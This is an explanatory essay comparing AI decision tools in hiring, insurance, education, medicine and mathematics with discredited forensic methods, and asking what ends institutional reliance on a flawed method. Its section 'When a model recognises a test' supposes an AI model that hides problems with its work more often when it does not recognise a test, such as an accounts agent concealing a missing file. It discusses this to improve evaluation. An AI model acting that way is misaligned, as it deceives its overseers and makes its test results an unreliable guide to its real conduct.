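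On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to reject wider classes that could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it. The company also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

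That last comparison would be strong evidence if it covered rejection rates, but it doesn't, and most job applications end in rejection or silence. Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, according to testimony cited by the applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

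### Predicting when a patient can go home

Health insurers also act on predictions. A program called nH Predict estimates how long an elderly patient leaving hospital will need nursing home care by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth ran the program. They allege that the company used the estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the program guides staff and families but does not make coverage decisions. Patients later sued Humana, another insurer, over the same tool.

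The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998, because nobody has checked the other 9,980. Patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases, although Michigan's unappealed fraud findings were wrong nearly as often as the appealed ones.

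In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families argue that the company had broken its contract, since its policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true. The families could win on the contract claim without anyone measuring how accurate nH Predict is, because the dispute is about who made the decisions.

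An insurer pays for some of its mistakes. If it stops covering care too early and the patient returns to hospital, it normally pays for the second stay. But if the family pays for the nursing home instead, the insurer's accounts show only a saving.

### Universities and AI-text detectors

Universities have often been quicker to drop a doubtful tool. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many of them already used, added an AI detector in April 2023 and said the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of human-written papers. Vanderbilt University switched it off that August. The university calculated that a 1 percent rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022. It also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector worked, and cited evidence that detectors are more likely to flag writing by people using a second language. Stanford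 researchers tested seven other detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays.

Australian Catholic University kept using Turnitin's detector until March 2025, when it abandoned the tool after finding it ineffective. In 2024 the university recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals, about nine in ten of them related to AI, and dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students waited months for a decision, and the university asked some for handwritten notes and browsing histories to show that they had done their own work.

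These universities learned about false accusations because the students they accused were still on campus and complained, whereas most rejected job applicants don't. But universities rarely hear about the AI-written essays they miss, so complaints push them to do without a detector even if their teachers are no better at spotting AI writing. Teachers may be much worse at it. At the University of Reading, researchers submitted AI-written exam answers under the names of invented students, and markers failed to flag 94 percent of them. A university that switches off its detector but keeps setting the same take-home essays prevents false accusations based on it, but may miss more AI-written work. Supervised exams avoid the problem, although they can't test everything an essay does.

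### Who carries the risk

Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that results will be accurate and limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If an employer pays $100,000 a year for a screening tool and then loses a $2 million discrimination case, such a contract leaves it with at least $1.9 million of the damages. The employer usually chooses the settings, but the vendor may be the only one who knows how the model works. If the model caused the error, the vendor may still pay very little. The rejected applicant had no say in how the contract divides the risk.

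Lin's agency ruling could move some of that cost to vendors, because a contract between two companies can't stop an applicant from suing either of them. Their contract still determines how they split the cost, and lawyers who represent employers now advise clients to negotiate those terms. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* recommends reviewing warranties, audit rights and indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses. Access to data also matters, given the dispute over who held the applicants' records.

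States have also begun to hold employers responsible for discrimination involving AI. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Europe is moving more slowly. In June the European Parliament voted to postpone the AI Act's duties for hiring systems until December 2027 (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*).

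Insurers could demand evidence before any court does. Armilla, which began selling cover for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and pays out if the model's performance later falls too far. The buyer therefore gets an assessment from a company that loses money if the assessment is too generous. Other insurers have preferred to avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. These clauses may make little difference to hiring tools, since employers usually insure against discrimination claims separately.

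### Does competition remove bad tools?

There are good reasons to expect firms to abandon bad tools faster than governments do. An employer that keeps rejecting able people loses them to rivals, who should do better as a result. A firm can also cancel a subscription without waiting for a legislature or a higher court. Vanderbilt dropped its detector within about four months, even without much commercial pressure, whereas Michigan took almost two years to stop its computer from making fraud findings without human review.

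The argument is weaker when rivals buy the same tool. Suppose a good applicant has a 30 percent chance of rejection at each of ten employers. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on the same score, the chance is 30 percent, and when they do reject her, no rival hires her and shows the others what they missed. Two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are reportedly Workday customers. They can configure its features differently or leave them off, so their decisions are less uniform than in this example, but they may not be independent.

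Competition has a weak record of removing flawed tests. Private employers kept using lie detectors until Congress restricted them, and Evolv, the scanner company, kept gaining customers after the FTC accused it of deceptive claims. Competition probably works best on tools whose mistakes visibly cost the firm money, such as a fraud filter that blocks so many genuine purchases that shoppers complain and leave. Firms get much weaker signals about the mistakes their hiring screens make.

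Fear of lawsuits might also lead an employer to go back to recruiters who are less accurate and more biased than its software. Software leaves scores that a plaintiff's expert can analyse, while a recruiter who skims a CV and puts it aside may leave no record. Before switching either way, the employer could have the software and the recruiters judge the same past applications, then follow up a random sample of the people each would have turned down.

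## What has ended reliance on a discredited method

Vanderbilt could drop its AI detector within months because it needed no one else's agreement. Institutions have usually taken longer to abandon forensic methods. The table lists six cases in which an institution stopped or greatly reduced its use of a doubtful method. One early doubt came from the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's research agency, which found in 1983 that studies had not established the polygraph's validity for screening. Another came from an American Medical Association panel, which concluded in 1985 that memories recovered under hypnosis were less reliable than ordinary ones.

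| Method | Authoritative doubt | Use stopped or shrank | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet-lead analysis | 2004, National Research Council | 2004, permanently in 2005 | The laboratory that ran the test |
| Hair comparison without DNA, at the FBI | 1996, Justice Department report on exonerations | By 2000 | A better test |
| Polygraph, most private employers | 1983, Office of Technology Assessment | 1988 | Act of Congress |
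| Bite marks, Texas | 2009, National Academy of Sciences | 2016 | A state commission |
| Police hypnosis of witnesses, Texas | 1985, American Medical Association | 2023 | State law |
| Fraud findings by computer alone, Michigan | 2014, a judge's ruling | 2015 | The agency, amid a backlog of appeals |

The delay ranged from a few months to 38 years. Six cases are too few to prove what caused the difference, but two are documented well enough to show how reliance ended.

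### Bullet lead and the FBI

When police can't find the murder weapon and the bullet is too mangled to show the marks of a barrel, an examiner can still compare its metal with that of cartridges from a suspect's home. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) describes how the FBI did this. The examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured seven elements, including arsenic, antimony and copper. For each element, he calculated a range from two standard deviations below the average to two above. If the two bullets' ranges overlapped for all seven elements, he called the bullets indistinguishable and testified that they probably came from the same source.

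The chemistry was good, and the council thought the FBI's instruments were the best available. The problem was what "source" meant, because one uniform batch of lead can yield anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill 240 to 700,000 boxes of 50. Manufacturers also mix their stock, and the FBI's own research had found bullets of 14 different compositions in a single box. Nobody knew how often two separate batches happened to have the same composition, or where the bullets from one batch ended up, and one shipment might have supplied half the gun owners in a small town.

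The FBI claimed a false match rate of 1 in 2,500. Even if that was right, it measured how often the test would confuse bullets of different composition. Jurors needed to know how many other people owned bullets that would match, and hair examiners could never supply the equivalent number for hair.

The council did not tell the FBI to stop using the test, and thought an examiner could still testify that a match made it more likely that the bullets came from the same batch, provided the testimony never mentioned boxes or the probability that the bullet was the defendant's. But the FBI suspended the test after the report and spent 14 months studying the recommendations. It abandoned the test in September 2005, mainly because neither scientists nor manufacturers could say how significant a match was (FBI (2007)). The courts had added some pressure. *FBI bullet test misses target* (Post (2005))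 reports that a New Jersey appeals court had just rejected the test and reversed a murder conviction. *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* (Gallagher (2005)) traces the test's downfall to a New Jersey woman's efforts to clear her brother of murder.

Bullet-lead analysis was easy to give up. Police forces across the country sent their bullets to the FBI, so there was no board of certified examiners to object and hardly any other laboratory to continue the work. The FBI had handled about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, or roughly 100 a year, and prosecutors had used the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them. Once the FBI laboratory stopped, prosecutors had no new results to offer, so no judge had to overrule a precedent.

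A method with many independent users is much harder to stop. A retired Ohio police officer teaches a two-day course on telling from a 911 call whether the caller is the killer. Sharman's *Zombie Forensics* reports that the FBI has warned about the technique twice, yet Illinois approved the course for credit towards certifying homicide investigators. The FBI can't stop local detectives from using what they learned. Jessica Logan is serving 33 years after a detective who had taken the course told a jury that he had heard "mostly all guilty indicators" in her call about her dying baby.

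Ending the test also did little for people it had already helped convict. In 2005 the FBI wrote to about 300 agencies that had received positive results. It had not determined that the matches were wrong (Sniffen, 2005, *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests*), and it left prosecutors to decide what to do. Two years later, an investigation by The Washington Post and *60 Minutes* cast doubt on at least 250 convictions (Death Penalty Information Center). The FBI conceded that its message might not have reached the right people, sent more letters, and began asking for transcripts of what its examiners had told juries.

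### Steven Chaney and the Texas commission

In June 1987 someone stabbed John and Sally Sweek to death in their Dallas apartment. Steven Chaney had bought cocaine there, and another customer gave his name to the police. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Ex parte Steven Mark Chaney* (2018) describes the other evidence against him: a thumbprint with no blood on it, a pair of tennis shoes with traces of possible blood, and a supposed bite mark on John's arm. Two forensic dentists told the jury that Chaney had made the mark, and one of them put the chance that someone else had made it at one in a million. Chaney got a life sentence.

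The Innocence Project took his case to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which the legislature had created in 2005 after scandals in the state's crime laboratories. The governor appoints its nine members, who include scientists and a prosecutor. The commission can recommend that courts stop hearing a method, but it can't order a judge to exclude anything. But it runs the accreditation of crime laboratories, and Texas law bars forensic analysis from criminal trials if whoever did it lacks accreditation. The commission's *Minutes from February 11, 2016 Bite Mark Analysis Panel Meeting* (2016) record its lawyer's view that this rule covered forensic dentists unless the commission exempted them, which it had not done.

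David Senn, who had long defended the method, told the panel at that meeting that research was slow but under way. The panel was troubled by Freeman and Pretty's results and by the lack of any follow-up. It voted unanimously to recommend a temporary moratorium on bite-mark evidence in Texas courts, and the full commission adopted the recommendation. Before courts heard such evidence again, dentists would need rigorous proficiency tests and tested criteria for recognising a human bite and telling an adult's from a child's. Some members doubted that it was safe even to let dentists rule suspects out, because a jury might assume that the one suspect not ruled out was the biter.

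The commission then asked the state's attorney general whether the accreditation rule applied. *Opinion No. KP-0127* (Texas Attorney General, 2017), issued the following January, concluded that the accreditation rule prevails over Texas's own Rule 702 where the two conflict, and that a court would probably let the commission refuse an exemption. An attorney general's opinion doesn't bind judges, but this one gave them a reason to exclude bite-mark evidence without first deciding that decades of rulings had been mistaken. It also shifted the burden to the method's practitioners, who now had to show that it worked, after forty years in which defendants had tried to prove in court that it didn't.

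Chaney left prison in October 2015 after 28 years, and in December 2018 the Court of Criminal Appeals declared him innocent. No DNA from the scene matched his (Dallas Observer), and the state's own investigation pointed to two associates of John Sweek's drug supplier. The prosecutors agreed with Chaney on every ground, but Alabama prosecutors fought Charles McCrory for years over the same kind of evidence.

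### Laws that reopen convictions

Chaney won partly under article 11.073 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure, which took effect in September 2013 and was the first law of its kind in the country. It applies when relevant scientific evidence was not available at trial or contradicts the science the prosecution used. The prisoner must show that the new evidence would be admissible and that, with it, the jury would probably not have convicted.

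The law came from the case of Neal Robbins, whom a jury convicted of murdering his girlfriend's baby daughter. The medical examiner later changed the cause of death from asphyxiation to "undetermined". In 2011 the Court of Criminal Appeals still refused him a new trial, because an undetermined cause didn't prove the original testimony false. Robbins applied again within days of the new law and won. Prosecutors then dropped the case.

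Few others have done as well. Texas Defender Service (2026), which represents prisoners, counted the decisions up to February 2026. The table combines its figures for two periods.

| Applicants | Decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentenced to death | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Others | 56 | 17 | 30% |
| Total | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Some applicants will be guilty and some claims weak, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the court is wrong. But the court turned away at least 37 of the 91 on procedural grounds, without considering the science, which is stronger evidence of a problem. Up to the end of 2023, the court granted 11 of the 32 applications that included a DNA claim (34 percent) and 4 of the 42 that did not (10 percent). The legislature wrote the law for all the sciences, but it works best for people who have DNA evidence, the one kind that can prove them innocent.

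Charles Flores, on death row in Texas since 1999, has tried three times to have his conviction overturned. A neighbour of the murdered woman told police that she had seen two white men with long hair, but Flores is Hispanic and had short hair. A police officer who had never hypnotised anyone before then hypnotised her, and 13 months after the crime she identified Flores in court. Texas barred evidence from police hypnosis in 2023, so a prosecutor could not use her testimony today. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals still refused to review Flores's latest claim, partly because he had not shown that his new evidence was previously unavailable. The US Supreme Court rejected his appeal on June 15, 2026, and Texas may still execute him because of that testimony (Ashby, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate’s hypnosis appeal*).

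A prisoner may be denied a new trial even when the prosecution supports one. Areli Escobar's case involved DNA work from a laboratory that later closed because its work was so poor, and the state's lawyers agreed that he deserved a new trial. Texas's top criminal court refused, saying he had not shown that the problems would have changed the verdict (Pitcher, 2026, *Texas’ top criminal court has stymied the state’s ‘junk science’ law*). In October 2025, the same court halted the execution of Robert Roberson, who was convicted of murder on a diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome, and sent his case back to a trial court. On December 4, 2026, his lawyers were still asking the trial court to set hearing dates, according to KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing*.

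California changed its law because of a bite-mark case. A dentist who had helped convict William Richards of murdering his wife withdrew his testimony, but in 2012 the state's Supreme Court upheld the conviction, ruling that a change of opinion didn't make the original opinion false. Two years later the legislature redefined false evidence to include expert opinions that the expert has repudiated or that later research has undermined. The court overturned Richards's conviction in 2016.

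### Advice that officials could refuse

PCAST's 2016 report had as much scientific authority as the review of bullet lead, and its criticism went deeper. Attorney General Loretta Lynch immediately said the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on what courts should admit. In January 2021 the department published a longer rebuttal, in which it denied that only the kinds of study PCAST wanted could establish a method's validity. That objection has some merit, because scientists do accept more than one kind of evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing error rates. Still, the Death Penalty Information Center's *Junk Science* credits the PCAST report with leading some jurisdictions to restrict or abandon techniques.

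The Justice Department set up the National Commission on Forensic Science with the Commerce Department in 2013. Its members included scientists, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Two-thirds of them had to agree on each recommendation, yet the commission made more than 40, and the Justice Department adopted most of them. By 2017 the commission was about to take up the harder question of how to measure error rates, and a majority of members asked for more time. The department refused, let the commission expire that April, and said it would continue the work internally.

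The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gave up bullet lead analysis after a fairly mild report but resisted PCAST's severe one. The most likely explanation is that accepting PCAST's standard would have invited challenges to many more old convictions. Few cases involved bullet lead, whereas police laboratories everywhere routinely use the firearms and shoeprint comparisons that PCAST had questioned.

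### Which causes mattered most

An independent source of ground truth was neither necessary nor sufficient to end reliance on a discredited method. The FBI dropped bullet-lead analysis without a count of false matches, while courts kept admitting bite-mark evidence even after DNA exposed repeated errors. The Texas figures suggest that ground truth matters far more to a person who has already lost in court.

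Institutions can more easily stop using a discredited test when they have a better one. The FBI's hair examiners, for example, could send the same hair for a DNA test. But the FBI also stopped comparing the lead in bullets, even though it had no replacement for that test in cases without a gun. The lack of a replacement can still give an institution an excuse to continue, as it does for agencies that use the polygraph.

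Lawsuits have done little to end reliance on discredited methods in criminal cases, because American law largely shields prosecutors and witnesses from being sued over what they do at trial. They have worked better against police departments and companies. Robert Williams's lawsuit changed Detroit's face recognition rules, and the sub-postmasters' lawsuit led to the disclosure of Horizon's error log.

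Reliance ended mainly because a body could stop the method by itself and would lose little by doing so. The FBI Laboratory was one such body, and the Texas commission came close once the accreditation rule gave its advice some force. PCAST and the national commission had the expertise but lacked the power to stop a method. When thousands of separate users rely on a method, usually only a legislature can stop it, as Congress did with private employers' use of polygraphs. Legislatures tend to be slow, and a ban on future use does not free people already imprisoned because of the method.

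Some AI tools have an owner who could act as quickly as the FBI did. OpenAI released a free detector of AI-written text in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it caught 26 percent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, so teachers could no longer use it. But OpenAI earned nothing from the detector. A vendor whose revenue depends on its product could also withdraw it, but would have much less reason to.

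Few outside bodies have the power to take a flawed AI tool out of use. The FTC's orders against Workado and Evolv don't do this, and neither does New York City's audit law. The EU's AI Act lets national authorities order an unsafe system off the market, though its requirements for hiring systems have been postponed. The closest American equivalent may be the Texas rule that keeps evidence out of court until someone accredits its source.

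People already harmed by an AI tool have less legal recourse than Texas prisoners. Article 11.073 covers only criminal convictions, so it would not help someone who lost benefits or a job because of a faulty score. Michigan's claimants got refunds because the state reviewed its old cases itself.

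## Where the comparison with AI fails

The polygraph, bite-mark comparison and hair microscopy are well known because institutions trusted them too much, so a history based on them will make trusting tests look foolish. Courts also deferred to DNA analysis and fingerprint comparison, and both did far better than those three when scientists examined them.

### What a sample of failures can show

Suppose prosecutors use 100 forensic methods, 20 of them bad. Court precedent supports all 20 bad methods and 72 of the 80 good ones. Of the 92 methods with precedent, 22 percent are bad, barely more than the 20 percent among all 100. Someone who studied only the failures might still treat precedent as a warning sign, because they would find it behind every one. Studying failures can show how a bad method survives, but not how common bad methods are or whether the next method will be bad.

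To judge a new method, a court needs to look for something that good methods have and bad ones lack. Measured error rates are a better guide than precedent or certified examiners, because fingerprint and bite mark analysis both had precedent and certified examiners. DNA analysts also know how common different genetic variants are, while hair examiners never had equivalent figures.

Courts admitted fingerprint evidence for most of a century before anyone ran the kind of study PCAST wanted. PCAST then judged the method valid, though with a substantial error rate. Courts had relied on precedent and practitioners' confidence, which left them roughly right about fingerprints but badly wrong about bite marks. An untested AI tool could also turn out to be excellent. The lack of evidence is a reason to test the tool before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the tool will fail.

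### Cheaper tests, and tests that can be repeated

Testing human examiners is slow. Freeman and Pretty got complete answers from only 39 forensic dentists. Software is much easier to test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnoses simulated patients, and puts the cost of running its AI model at about 15 cents a case. The 21 doctors in the same study spent about 150 hours making 764 diagnoses, an average of 11.8 minutes each.

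Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free cases, which would cost $450 to run at 15 cents each. The tester would still need cases with known answers, and collecting those can cost far more than running the software. The AI may also have seen the answers during training. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues held back their 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones.

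A tester can also rerun a case with one detail changed. Dror and colleagues did something similar with fingerprint examiners, but tested only five. With software, a tester could submit 1,000 cases twice, adding a note the second time that the police already have a suspect in mind, and count how many answers change. Some AI systems give different answers to the same question, as Copilot did in *Weber*, but repeating each case 20 times would measure that variation too.

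When the FBI stopped using bullet-lead analysis, prosecutors had to work out which convictions had depended on it. A firm that logs every output of its AI system, with the version that produced it, can list the people affected by a mistake much faster.

AI systems also improve, while the polygraph has barely changed in a century. On the diagnostic cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 49.3 percent of the time, and its o3 model, released about a year later, was right 78.6 percent of the time. Bad results therefore go out of date as well as good ones, and an agency that rejects AI because of a two-year-old error rate may be judging a product that is no longer sold.

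### MAI-DxO and the cost of refusing

Microsoft published newer results for MAI-DxO in *Science* on October 22, 2026. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time. Physicians found it 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

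All of these patients were simulated. In the 2025 version of the test, the doctor or AI was given two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered examinations. A separate language model had the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If the doctors in the real case had never ordered an examination, this model made up a plausible result. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the true one. Physicians reviewed 508 of the replies from the model with the case file and found problems in eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

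MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of them argues against the leading theory, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, the o3 model fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and made the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests and visits. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

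The size of the advantage depends partly on the conditions set for the doctors. In 2025 they could not use references, in case they found the published cases online, and MAI-DxO's score of 80 percent was four times theirs. With references allowed in 2026, the ratio fell to about 2.3. The doctors were also generalists working alone, who might have referred such patients to a specialist. None of the hard cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure a false positive rate. A system that always suggested a rare disease might score well on these cases but lead to biopsies for healthy people.

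Another test found a smaller gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, given emergency patients' profiles and histories, diagnosed 67 percent of cases correctly or nearly correctly, compared with 55 percent for physicians. The model worked from text alone, while a doctor can also see how ill someone looks. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York hospital system, who was not involved in the test, called the technology "possibly ready for prime time." He thought the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

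Trusting AI too little could be the more harmful mistake. In the simulated emergencies, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 330 more patients per 1,000 than the physicians did. If only a tenth of that advantage held in a real hospital that sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, waiting two years to adopt the system would leave about 3,300 people with a wrong diagnosis they could have avoided. A correct diagnosis would have changed the treatment for some of them, but not all.

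These errors stay hidden, just as the hair examiners' did. A patient whose doctor misses a diagnosis doesn't learn that a program would have caught it, and lawyers and reporters are unlikely to find out either. Adopting the program may not prevent these errors, since doctors prone to algorithm aversion could overrule it when it is right.

A hospital can measure MAI-DxO's accuracy before anyone relies on it. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the tool and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the study will test how well the tool sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. No comparable trial of bite-mark comparison took place before dentists began testifying.

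### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a reader can often check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9 percent of them. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed, but if the maker of a lie detector published only its best 9 percent of cases, the results would be worthless as a measure of accuracy.

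About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the others in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. By contrast, Santae Tribble waited more than 30 years for anyone to show that the hairs in his case were not his.

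Even a machine-checked proof needs some human attention. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but someone must check that this statement is the theorem in the paper. According to the mathematics blog Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, though an impressive one. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

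A reader who sees "checked in Lean" and looks no further is relying on procedural authority. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends tests to run before drawing conclusions from AI-written code, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release. It also mentions a fault in Lean itself, of a kind that could let it accept an invalid proof. But mathematicians can settle these doubts by reading the theorem statement and running the code through a corrected checker, whereas a juror had no way to settle doubts about a hair match.

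Some office and legal work has a similar check. A clerk can look up a case that a chatbot cites, and an accountant can redo a sum. But an employer who asks a chatbot which applicant would make the best manager cannot look up the answer.

### New versions and shared flaws

A forensic dentist tested in March is much the same dentist in September, but a software company may have replaced its AI model twice by then. The new model will often be better overall but still make mistakes the old one didn't. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the new one corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes but gets 30 of the other 900 wrong. The new model is right 950 times, but 30 of its 50 mistakes are new, and staff who had learned to watch for the old mistakes may not recognise the new ones.

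The buyer can keep a private set of test cases and run them again after each update, which costs little. Courts will find it harder to keep up with updates, because a ruling takes months and a precedent attached to a product's name may outlast several versions. A defendant needs the error rate of the version that produced the evidence, but the company may no longer be able to run that version.

A flaw in a widely used model also affects every user at once. If two agencies use the same software on the same data, the second result will usually repeat the first, so it adds little evidence that the first was correct. The five opinions from MAI-DxO's panel are not independent either, although using a panel did improve its results.

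One advantage of shared flaws is that a company can repair them everywhere with one update. The FBI could not do that for the hundreds of state and local hair analysts it had trained. But the company has to discover the flaw first, and users who compare results may be reassured because their copies of the software agree.

### When a model recognises a test

Human examiners may take more care when they know someone is testing them. Tests of an advanced AI model may have a similar problem if the model can tell a test from ordinary work.

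Suppose a model conceals a problem with its work in 5 percent of ordinary tasks, but in only 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 2 percent (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5), less than half the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5 percent.

Signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that it behaves better during the test. Behaving differently when tested also matters more for some tasks than others. A simple face-matching program compares two images in the same way whether or not a tester supplied them. But an AI agent that handles a company's accounts can hide a missing file or report it, so testers also need to examine a sample of its real work. They should compare its reports with the files too, because the agent may not mention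 that a file is missing.

### Soon, late or never

Forensic history is most useful for predicting what will happen when institutions don't find out whether a system was right. With many AI tools, institutions learn about one kind of mistake but not the other. In the table, a false alarm means the system wrongly flags someone as ill, dangerous, dishonest or a bad risk, and a miss means it wrongly clears them.

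| AI use | When a false alarm becomes known | When a miss becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons scanner | Within seconds, when staff open the bag | Only if someone finds or uses the weapon |
| Medical diagnosis | Days to months later, after more tests | Days to years later, if the patient gets worse |
| Credit scoring | Never, because the bank doesn't lend | Months or years later, when the borrower defaults |
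| Screening job applicants | Never, because nobody hires the applicant | Within months, at work |
| Detecting AI-written essays | Sometimes, if the student has drafts | Almost never |

When users soon find out whether an AI's output was right, the AI is more like a weather forecaster than a hair examiner. Users can count its mistakes, so a bad tool should lose their trust quickly. But counting mistakes only helps if users act on the count. Michigan's unemployment agency kept issuing automatic fraud findings while judges were overturning most of those that people appealed.

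Late feedback is useful if it covers nearly everyone. A hospital that follows up all its patients for a year can learn how often an AI diagnosis was wrong. If it hears only from patients who return, it may misjudge the error rate, because patients with a wrong diagnosis may go to another hospital or die at home.

The forensic record is the best guide to cases where no one learns whether the tool was right unless someone checks. A bank that refuses a loan or an employer that rejects an applicant is in much the same position as the FBI's hair examiners were before DNA testing. They won't discover the tool's errors just by using it, and years of use without complaints will look like evidence that it works.

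Institutions can sometimes create the missing feedback. A bank could lend $1,000 each to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom its software would refuse. If 40 repaid nothing and the other 60 repaid in full, the bank would lose about $40,000 but learn that its software was turning away many people who would have repaid. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with suspected spies or with people a court might send to prison, so those uses need stronger evidence beforehand.

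The same general-purpose model can appear in several rows of the table. A hospital might have good evidence that a model diagnoses patients more accurately than its doctors, while its personnel department uses that model to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The hospital would learn very little from the diagnostic results about whether the model was choosing good nurses.
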